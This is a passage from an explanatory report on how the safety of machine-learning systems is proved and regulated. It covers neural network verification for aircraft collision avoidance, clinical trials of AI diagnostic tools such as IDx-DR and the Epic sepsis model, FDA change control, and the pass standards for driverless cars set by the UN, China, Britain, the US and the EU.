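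These proofs give little information about the images between the tested ones. Each test image has 3,072 colour values, and a range of 2/255 either side of one value covers about 1.6% of the possible brightness levels. Across all 3,072 values, the range covers about 1 in 10⁵⁵⁰⁰ of the possible images. Most of the others are meaningless noise, so this fraction exaggerates the gap, but a new photograph of the same object from another angle would also fall far outside the range. The 66.0% is therefore still an estimate from a sample, with the same limits as an ordinary accuracy score.

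Local robustness also means only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. If a network mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow and is robust at that image, it will make the same mistake on every slightly altered copy.

Some researchers have tried to describe more realistic changes. One of the competition's test sets covers the images a camera would produce if it moved slightly, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a second neural network to generate pictures of a car at a chosen distance. Verifiers can then check that the first network's estimate is close to the chosen distance, for a range of distances and four numbers that control the surroundings. The proof therefore deals with five inputs instead of thousands of pixels. However, it covers only pictures the generator can produce, and someone still has to test how closely these resemble real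 camera images.

### When each advisory is reasonable but the aircraft still collide

In flight, each advisory changes the aircraft's path and so affects the network's next input. Suppose an intruder is straight ahead, and a turn in either direction would avoid it. If the network alternates between left and right every second, each advisory is reasonable on its own, but the aircraft continues almost straight towards the intruder. To rule this out, a proof has to include the aircraft's movement as well as the network. Engineers call this closed-loop verification.

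One approach is to find a set S of safe states that the system can never leave. If s is the current state, π(s) is the controller's output and f gives the state one step later, the verifier has to prove:

if s is in S, then f(s, π(s)) is also in S

If this holds for every state in S, a system that starts in S never leaves it, because each step that begins in S also ends there. The proof therefore has to cover only one step, however long the flight lasts.

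The 2026 competition included 12 checks of this kind, on control tasks whose states are two to six numbers. The developers combined the controller, the physics and a learned description of the safe states into a single network of at most about 4,000 parameters. Three tools settled all 12 checks, proving six and refuting six. Closed-loop proof is therefore feasible for small systems, as long as f describes the real physics accurately.

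Katz and colleagues left the closed-loop question for ACAS Xu to future work. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran addressed it in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). They divided the possible states into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to find the cells that could lead to one. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory immediately and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favoured the system. They still found encounters in which following the networks' advisories led to a collision. Katz and colleagues had used Reluplex to prove most of their chosen properties for the same family of prototype networks, but those properties together did not guarantee collision avoidance.

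### How large a network can be, and whether to trust the tool

Verifiers have become much faster since 2017. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks, proving 139 and refuting 47, within a limit of 116 seconds each. The checks included the five on which Reluplex had timed out. Hardware has improved too, so better methods account for only part of the speedup.

The leading tools first calculate approximate limits on the network's output, like the first estimate of 0 to 2 in the two-unit example. They split the problem into cases only if those limits are too loose. They use graphics processors to examine many cases at once. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the competition's main track.

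Image networks remain harder to verify than ACAS Xu. On classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best tool settled 160 of 200 local robustness checks, with a limit of 100 seconds each. The researchers who supplied these checks had removed any that a simple method could prove, so the tool would probably settle a larger share of ordinary cases. Another researcher supplied 60 checks, chosen to include many difficult ones, and the best tool settled only 38 of them.

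The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the number of parameters. Two tools settled 20 of 21 checks on the networks that generate pictures of cars, which have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters but only five inputs. By contrast, the competition's version of YOLO, an object detector from the same family as the one in SMIRK, uses a much smaller network than the original and images of only 52 by 52 pixels. Tools cannot yet prove properties of the detectors that developers would want to put in a car.

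Most proofs also treat numbers as exact, but aircraft computers round them. If two advisories have almost the same score, rounding could change which is lower. Reluplex itself rounded its calculations to save time. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result. Engineers can reduce the problem by proving that the best score is lower than every other score by more than any possible rounding error. Some tools, such as PyRAT, can also account for rounding when they run on ordinary processors.

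The verifier can also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, the fourth-place tool, and one from the winner as incorrect or missing a valid counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check. Some of the competition's test sets therefore contain problems with known answers. A longer-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would also reduce the need to trust how a verifier was written. This already matters because the developers of the second-place tool built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

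### What aviation regulators accept

DO-178C's tracing of requirements to code fails for trained networks. For these, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes learning assurance, which is evidence that the data and training process produced a model that meets its requirements and works on inputs outside its training data. EASA developed the idea in a concept paper whose second edition came out in March 2024, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

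Formal proof can provide part of this evidence. In 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace published a report on using proof for learning assurance. Collins has also supplied the competition with three networks that predict how much longer an aircraft component will last. The properties checked include local robustness and whether certain changes in the sensor readings always move the prediction in the expected direction. Seven tools settled all 62 checks, proving 45 and refuting 17. Most of these properties concern small ranges around individual sensor records, so the developers still have to show that the records represent real use.

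EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025 and opened it to consultation for three months (AIN, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025). The proposal covers AI that assists a person (Level 1) and AI that works together with a person (Level 2) (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

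Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA's proposal as also "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and ruling out safety-related systems that continue to learn in use. A network with fixed weights, like those for ACAS Xu, would meet the second condition, but an unmanned aircraft that followed the network's advisories with nobody supervising it would probably go beyond Level 2. For now, the limit on criticality should also keep learned components out of functions subject to the billion-hour target.

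The industry standard that would describe the work in detail has taken longer than planned. Two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. Slides from the same month by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed 31 December 2026.

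The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has set out principles rather than a detailed method. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires AI to be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. Airways Magazine reports that the roadmap distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn, and favours introducing AI gradually so that safety methods can develop with experience. On its *Technical Discipline* page about machine learning, the FAA accepts that traditional design assurance is not enough for machine learning systems.

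*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 research project, also calls for new standards and certification processes specific to AI. The methods it assessed include runtime monitors and plans for what an aircraft should do if its learned component fails.

Neither regulator treats proof as a replacement for testing. In a 2026 paper for aviation authorities, the evidence EASA expects includes robustness testing, performance monitoring, and controls on the quality and representativeness of the data. For a network like those in ACAS Xu, proof could replace the search for wrong advisories within a stated range of inputs. Engineers would still have to run the finished software on the aircraft's own computer, measure how inaccurate or late its sensor readings can be, and check in flight that the aircraft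 turns as the model predicts. They would also need to simulate encounters, drawn according to the operational profile, with intruders that turn, climb or respond to their own advisories.

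## Diabetic eye screening and pass marks fixed before the trial

Aviation regulators are still working out how to approve learned components, but since April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed one, IDx-DR, to make a medical diagnosis without requiring a doctor to check it. IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. The FDA based its decision mainly on a clinical trial, and the company had to state before the trial how accurate the system needed to be.

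### The IDx-DR trial

Doctors can treat diabetic retinopathy best if they find it early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. IDx-DR is software that screens for the disease in primary care offices. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and the software checks that they are clear enough to analyze. Several neural networks then look for signs such as bleeding, and another trained algorithm combines their results. The system reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist.

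In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 adults with diabetes at ten US primary care sites. None of the adults had symptoms or an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. The trial therefore tested the whole procedure as a clinic would carry it out, including beginners' mistakes.

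On the same visit, a professional photographer took wider, three-dimensional photographs with a different camera and scanned the thickness of the retina. Three experienced readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without seeing the software's answers, and the majority grade served as the test oracle. IDx, which makes the system, paid for the trial. To prevent interference, an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the results from IDx until the end.

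Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. The trial set a limit for each:

| Measure | Limit set in advance | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

These results cover the 819 patients who had both an answer from IDx-DR and an expert grade. The system detected 173 of the 198 with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The percentages in the table differ slightly from those calculated directly from these counts because they come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model also corrects for the trial's deliberate recruitment of some higher-risk patients.

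Both results are above their limits, but the interval for sensitivity extends well below 85%. The formal statistical test was easier to pass because it required only evidence that the true sensitivity was above 75% and the true specificity above 77.5%. By a standard calculation, detecting about 81% of the 198 cases would have been enough to pass on sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is 87.4%, a trial would need about 1,700 patients with the disease to have an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 85%.

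These figures are somewhat uncertain because they leave out 73 patients who completed the procedures. IDx-DR could not read the photographs of 33, and the other 40 had no complete expert grade. If IDx-DR was wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would be 80.7%, which still passes the formal test but falls below the 85% limit.

An almost identical version had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory study. Abràmoff and colleagues give several reasons why the software detected a smaller share in the trial. In the trial, beginners took worse photographs and the patients were less selected. The trial's experts also had wider, three-dimensional photographs, whereas experts in the laboratory study graded the same images as the software. The laboratory study could not count disease that those images did not show, so part of the drop came from the trial's better test oracle.

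### Why the FDA accepted missed cases

Abràmoff and colleagues designed the trial with advice from the FDA. They write that the pass marks reflected regulatory requirements and the number of patients they expected to enrol. Expected enrolment concerns what the trial could practically show, not how many missed cases patients can tolerate. The FDA's own summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *IDx-DR* (2018), gives the same explanation and does not derive the 85% figure from the harm of missed cases.

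The FDA explained why some missed cases were acceptable. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later screening can catch a case that an earlier one missed. Patients should also continue to have yearly eye examinations, which may catch some of the rest. The system also detected 37 of the 38 patients whose disease threatened their sight, although with so few patients the 95% confidence interval runs from 86% to almost 100%.

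The argument about repeat screening is weaker than it looks, because a second screening will probably repeat the first one's mistake until the disease gets worse. IDx-DR misses 12.8% of cases, and it would miss only 1.6% twice in a row if screenings were independent. But in a separate study, 24 people were each screened ten times, with different operators and cameras, and for 23 of them every usable set of photographs gave the same result. The yearly examination is not a reliable backup either, because so many patients do not attend.

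The best argument for accepting these errors is that the alternative, examination by an eye doctor, also misses many cases. In three earlier studies, eye doctors who examined patients directly detected only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard. Those studies involved different patients, so they do not show how the doctors would have done in this trial. Low attendance adds to the missed cases. If half of patients are never examined and are as likely as the others to have retinopathy, even perfect doctors would find only half of the cases. IDx-DR can reach more of these patients, but it protects their sight only if those it refers go to a specialist.

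### Missed cases and false referrals among 1,000 patients

To turn the percentages into numbers of patients, a clinic also needs the prevalence, which is the share of its patients who have the disease. Among the trial's patients whom the researchers had not recruited for their higher risk, 97 of 500 had more than mild retinopathy, or 19.4%. For 1,000 such patients:

missed cases = 1,000 × 0.194 × (1 − 0.872) ≈ 25

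false referrals = 1,000 × (1 − 0.194) × (1 − 0.907) ≈ 75

IDx-DR would correctly refer 169 patients and correctly clear 731. Given the uncertainty in its sensitivity, it could miss from 17 to 35 patients. These figures assume every patient gets a result. In the trial, about 4% did not get one, and they also needed a referral.

The same system would produce different numbers in clinics with a different prevalence:

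| Patients with the disease | Missed cases per 1,000 | False referrals per 1,000 | Referred patients who have the disease | Cleared patients who have the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 88 | 33% | 0.7% |
| 19.4% | 25 | 75 | 69% | 3.3% |
| 40% | 51 | 56 | 86% | 8.6% |

When the disease is rare, most referrals are false alarms, and a negative result becomes less reassuring as the disease becomes more common. Sensitivity can also differ between clinics, because advanced disease is easier to detect than early disease and clinics may see different mixes of the two.

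### Google's eye-screening system in Thai clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes the use of a similar system, developed by Google, in 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses there had been photographing patients' eyes and emailing the images to specialists, who typically replied after one or two weeks. Google's system could give an answer while the patient waited.

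Google had trained the system on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones. The nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in badly lit rooms, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Those patients were told to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse could see no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, because the system had to upload each image. One nurse told Beede and colleagues that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

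This was distribution shift, since the photographs differed from those the model was trained on. The rejection rule worked as a runtime monitor and probably prevented some wrong diagnoses, but it also led to unnecessary referrals, which an accuracy score does not include. If a fifth of 1,000 patients get no result and 19.4% of those have retinopathy, the clinic has to refer 200 extra people, about 160 of whom do not need it.

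In response, Google changed the study's procedure so that specialists reviewed the rejected images together with the patient's records before deciding on a referral, according to its *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. A larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), covered 7,651 patients and found the system 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Specialists checked every image as a precaution, so the study is not evidence of how safely the system would work alone. The system's accuracy is compatible with the problems Beede and colleagues saw, because a model can be right about most images and still be hard to use in a crowded clinic.

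### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. In 2018, the medical records company Epic released a model that warns hospital staff which patients may develop it. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, although no independent study had tested it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

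They measured the probability that the model would give a random patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5. Epic claimed between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documents, but the Michigan result was 0.63 (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). At the hospital's chosen alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases. For every 1,000 hospital stays, it raised an alert in about 180, of which 22 involved sepsis, and missed another 44 cases.

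Much of the gap came from the test oracle, because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so some of the model's warnings gave them no new information.

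A later study in two county emergency departments in Texas found no better results. The model detected only 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*).

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, scoring between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

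Even the improved model needs a separate test in each hospital. The alert threshold that detected 60% of cases was a score of 14 at one hospital and 37 at another. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all cases. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model detected there from 60% to about 42%.

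The score also depends on how testers count the predictions, because the model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from June 2026, gives the second version a score of 0.86 when each patient counts once, but 0.62 when each prediction does. The 0.86 describes how well the model picks out patients over a whole stay, while the 0.62 is closer to what a nurse needs to know when an alert appears.

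### What a randomised trial adds

The tests described so far compare a model's answers with a reference diagnosis. They do not show whether patients are better off, because that also depends on what doctors do with the answers. A randomised trial can measure the effect on patients by assigning them at random to care with or without the system. With enough patients, the two groups will be similar in other respects, so a large difference in outcomes probably comes from the system.

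*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Swedish MASAI trial did this for breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Half of the trial's 105,934 women had this standard reading. For the other half, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the riskiest mammograms, and one read the rest.

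The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of the last one. These cancers show up whether or not anyone noticed them on the mammogram, so the trial did not have to rely only on people reading the same images. The researchers decided in advance that the AI-supported method would pass if it increased the rate of interval cancers by less than 20%.

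There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a reduction of 12%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the method passed narrowly, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. AI support reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, so a result that was no worse could still justify using it.

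Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial's percentages imply that screening found 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI support. Some of the 76 extra cancers found at screening may have been growing too slowly to cause symptoms within two years, and finding those early could still help. Others might never have caused harm. Sensitivity rises in either case, because every cancer found at screening counts as a success. A longer trial would be needed to show whether fewer women die.

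The results also apply only to the software MASAI tested and the way the trial used it. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on stored Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. It looks like an improvement, but nobody has repeated the trial with it.

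Randomised trials can also test whether a system improves attendance. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that in the ACCESS trial, every young person with diabetes who was offered an autonomous eye test completed it. Only 22% of the control group, who were referred to an eye doctor, completed their examination. For a screening programme, this difference may matter more than a few percentage points of sensitivity.

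### Changing a device after approval

As with driverless cars, a software update can make earlier test results obsolete. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it required the company to have a protocol stating which changes were large enough to need another application.

The evidence for later versions has depended on what changed. A 2021 application contained software checks and a study of whether untrained staff could use the new interface, but no new clinical data, according to the record kept by Innolitics (2021). For a modified algorithm in 2022, the company used an existing set of images, according to another Innolitics record. In 2023 it ran a new clinical study for a successor with a handheld camera, which takes one image per eye and covers less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes that study, which took place at eight primary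 care sites and again had its pass criteria registered in advance.

Since a change in US law in December 2022, manufacturers have also been able to ask the FDA to approve future changes together with the device. They do this in a predetermined change control plan. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends three parts:

- a description of each planned change, such as retraining the model on images from a second camera
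- a protocol for making and testing the change, including the results it must achieve before release
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the changes could affect one another

If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, provided it follows the protocol. A change outside the plan may still need one. This extends the practice of fixing a pass mark in advance to versions that do not yet exist.

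A plan may allow many updates, which gives inadequate versions more chances to pass. Suppose each test has a 2.5% chance of passing a version that is exactly at the limit and therefore should fail. If a manufacturer tests ten such versions on separate samples, there is a 22% chance that at least one will pass. If every test uses the same images, developers may gradually fit the model to them. A sound plan therefore needs fresh test data. It should also compare each version with the original as well as with the one before it, because small losses could add up over a series of updates.

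### How well manufacturers test devices, and how often they recall them

IDx-DR's trial was unusually thorough. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 903 devices. Only 56% of the summaries reported a clinical performance study, and 24% stated that there had been none. Most devices reach the market because they are similar to an existing one, a route that often requires no new clinical trial. Some devices may have had tests that the summaries left out, but doctors choosing a device cannot check those tests.

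*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices, or about 6%. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error. The 6% figure is not a failure rate, because a recall can be a simple software update, the fault may have nothing to do with the learned component, and many devices were too new to have much of a record.

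Recalls also depend on someone noticing the fault. If IDx-DR wrongly clears a patient, years may pass before anyone learns of the mistake, if anyone ever connects it with the test. The special conditions that the FDA set for IDx-DR in 2018 cover testing, training, labelling and changes, but they do not require the company to keep measuring the device's sensitivity in use. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 encourages manufacturers of AI devices to plan for monitoring after release, and later that year the agency asked for public comments on ways to do this.

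Specialists could examine a random sample of the patients whom the eye-screening system has cleared. At the trial's sensitivity and a prevalence of 19.4%, about 3.3% of cleared patients would have the disease. If sensitivity had fallen to 75%, 6.2% would have it. Examining about 350 cleared patients would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference, which is a modest effort for a system that more than 1,000 clinics have used, according to its manufacturer.

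## Laws that say how safe is safe enough

Lawmakers have mostly avoided setting numerical pass marks for driverless cars like the two percentages IDx-DR's makers had to name before their trial began. The UN, China and Britain use a careful human driver as the standard and leave the manufacturer to argue that its car is as good. US officials want tests with definite results but have not finished writing them. None of these pass marks for driverless cars was yet in force in December 2026.

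The rules mainly concern cars at Levels 3 and 4 of the industry's automation scale. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car needs no driver within its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to drive in.

| Rules | What the car must do | Evidence | Who judges | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN | Match a competent and careful driver, without unreasonable risk | Safety case, audits, tests, monitoring in use | National approval authority or appointed assessor | Due in force at the end of January 2027 |
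| China | Match a competent and attentive driver, without unreasonable risk | Check of the company, safety case, confirmatory tests | Independent test bodies, with a ministry controlling market access | Published, in force from 1 July 2027 |
| Britain | Match careful and competent drivers and improve road safety overall | Type approval and evidence of safe, lawful driving | Secretary of State for Transport | Draft principles, awaiting a final text and Parliament's approval |
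| US | Pass tests of set driving skills | Test results | Manufacturer certifies, regulator enforces | In development |

### A careful driver instead of an average one

Clinch and Chamberlayne point out in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that a careful driver is a stricter comparison than an average one, who may be tired or distracted. Under British law, a person drives carelessly if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. Courts apply that test to what someone did on one occasion. It was never meant as a crash rate, and nobody has the mileage figures needed to calculate one for careful drivers, or for the attentive driver in Waymo's simulations.

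Manufacturers therefore have to define a careful driver themselves. Draft UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, has them explain their definition and does not treat any one method as best. One method is to model the driver, as in UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for cars that keep their lane on motorways. Its model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge a risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking of about 7.6 m/s².

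Suppose the automated car is travelling at 30 m/s when another car cuts in at 20 m/s, so the gap shrinks by 10 metres a second. The model driver closes 11.5 metres before braking, about 5.5 metres while the braking builds up and about 4 metres at full braking:

11.5 + 5.5 + 4 = 21 metres

A careful driver would avoid the collision only if the other car leaves a gap of more than 21 metres when it cuts in, and the automated car should avoid it in those cases too. A track test can check this with a clear pass or fail, but it can't show how often such cut-ins happen or whether the car would notice a motorcycle cutting in at dusk.

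### The UN rules

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the same requirements under two treaties. Members of the 1958 agreement, which include the EU, Japan and Britain, recognise each other's approvals. The US, China and Canada voted under the 1998 agreement, whose rules are only templates that each country may adopt, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gave members of the 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object.

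The January draft stated that a car's driving "shall not cause a collision" but set no quantitative limits, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. Manufacturers must present a safety case arguing that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, and support it with tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. Authorities can audit the evidence and ask for more tests. After approval, manufacturers must keep monitoring the cars and report safety problems. A session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the rules as relying more on these duties than on strict pass/fail tests.

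The result will depend heavily on which authority reads the safety case. During drafting, Switzerland asked whether countries that receive cars approved elsewhere also need the competence required of approval authorities. Britain's representative replied that only the authority granting the approval needs it. One weak authority could therefore let a car into many countries.

Like the UN rules, the EU's 2022 rule for fully automated vehicles supplements tests with the manufacturer's own documents, as its text on EUR-Lex explains. But an annex adds an indicative limit of one death in 10 million hours of operation, and lets manufacturers propose another measure if they can justify it. By the zero-failure bound, supporting that limit takes 30 million hours without a death. At the 25 mph that RAND assumed for its test fleet, this is 750 million miles, nearly three times what Waymo had driven by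 June 2026. A regulator can't realistically demand that much driving before approval, so a claim to meet the limit has to rest on a wider argument.

### China's confirmatory tests

China's GB 44721-2026 follows the UN approach but adds a fixed set of tests. Regulators approved it on 30 July 2026, according to Legal Daily (2026). It replaces a voluntary standard from 2024 and covers passenger and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4, but not automated parking.

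The assessment has three parts, according to Beijing Youth Daily (2026). Assessors examine whether the company can manage safety throughout the vehicle's life. They also check that its safety case is complete and sound. Independent laboratories then test the car on a track, on the road and in simulation, following three national standards. Compared with the UN rules, the Chinese standard has more detailed requirements for each level of automation and a common set of test scenarios.

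Using the same scenarios for every manufacturer makes their cars easier to compare and stops a company from choosing only situations its car handles well. Such scenarios suit some requirements better than others. For example, China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) explains that a Level 3 car must bring itself to the safest state it can if the person in it ignores a request to take over. A laboratory can check this directly by having someone ignore the request.

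The comparison with an attentive driver is much harder to test. If a car handled 100 randomly chosen conflicts without a failure, that would show only that it fails in fewer than about 3% of such conflicts. Published scenarios are not a random sample, and developers can prepare for them, so passing them supports an even weaker claim. This may be why the standard calls the tests confirmatory and puts them after the safety case.

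Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* lists 18 vehicle manufacturers among the standard's main drafters, including BYD and Xiaomi, along with subsidiaries of Huawei and Baidu. These companies know the technology better than most officials do, but they have an interest in a standard their own cars can meet.

### Britain's ten principles

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally, and must take account of a statement of safety principles. The Act's two aims for that statement are that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and that their use should make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be.

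National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* sets out the ten draft principles that the government published in June 2026. Most describe good driving, such as adapting to the weather, behaving predictably and responding to emergency services. Under the sixth, which is about how risk is shared, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

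The tenth is in effect a legal requirement to get the operational profile right. If a company compares its cars with human drivers, the data must come from comparable places and circumstances and be representative enough of Great Britain. Waymo's record in Phoenix would not be enough for London, where the roads, the weather and the number of pedestrians are different.

techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from a trade association for technology companies, supports building the principles from behaviour instead of numerical targets. Clinch and Chamberlayne, whose law firm also responded to the consultation, find some of the wording weak. The draft asks vehicles to "seek to minimise" risk, and the firm wanted a duty to take active steps. It also thought that being "considerate" around vulnerable people sounded like less than careful and competent driving.

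The consultation closed on 9 September. A test can show that a car keeps to the speed limit or slows down in rain. But the minister must decide whether an increase in risk is disproportionate, which is a judgement about who should bear that risk, and defend the decision in public. According to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*, the Act also requires the minister to assess the performance of the whole self-driving fleet every year, so the minister must keep judging safety after cars are authorised.

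### The American plan for objective tests

US law makes the UN approach difficult to copy. Federal safety standards have to be specific and objective because manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of asking the government for approval, and a manufacturer cannot certify that it has persuaded an official. The US regulator, NHTSA, asked for comments on the UN draft in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), but Sidley's lawyers think the US almost certainly won't turn it into domestic rules.

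The agency instead plans to define "behavioral competencies", which are driving skills that every automated car must have, with a test for each. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Stillman that a manufacturer should "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements (*US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*). He wants the rules finished before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. An opinion article in Streetsblog USA described them as still under development in late 2026.

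We can be certain of a test's result and still not know whether the system is safe. In the University of Michigan's trial of Autoware, even the passes were weak evidence of safety. The details of each test also matter a great deal, as Waymo's school-bus recall showed. According to the Streetsblog article, the tests should include situations where the ordinary rules don't apply, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and should set limits on what remote assistants can authorise.

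Objective tests have an advantage over safety cases because a manufacturer cannot argue its way to a pass if its car fails. They would work well as a minimum requirement, especially for kinds of failure that have already happened, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof that a car is as safe as a careful driver.

### "Appropriate" accuracy in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers many uses of AI, so its safety standard is vague. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", along with robustness and cybersecurity, throughout their life. High-risk systems include some that sort emergency calls, control critical infrastructure or act as safety components in products such as lifts. Cars and aircraft are mostly exempt from these duties because they have their own safety laws, although the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it updates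 those laws.

Suppose two companies sell software that picks out the most urgent emergency calls. One detects 90% of them and the other 99%. In the instructions for use, both companies must state their software's accuracy and how they measured it. Article 9 also requires them to test against metrics and thresholds fixed beforehand, much as IDx had to. But neither article sets a minimum detection rate, so each company chooses its own threshold and has to justify it as suitable for the system's purpose.

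For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the company also carries out the assessment itself, though authorities can investigate later. For AI in regulated products, the assessment is part of the product's existing approval procedure, which may involve an outside body.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. Once the European Commission has published a reference to a harmonised standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching part of the Act. The Commission originally asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures meant to make the main standards available by the end of 2026, and released the first draft, on quality management, for public comment. A separate draft covers accuracy and robustness.

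Lawmakers postponed the duties mainly because the standards were late. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the date for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The standards will probably give more guidance on how to measure accuracy than on how much accuracy is enough, because the same text has to cover both lifts and emergency call centres.

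### Whether to wait for better cars

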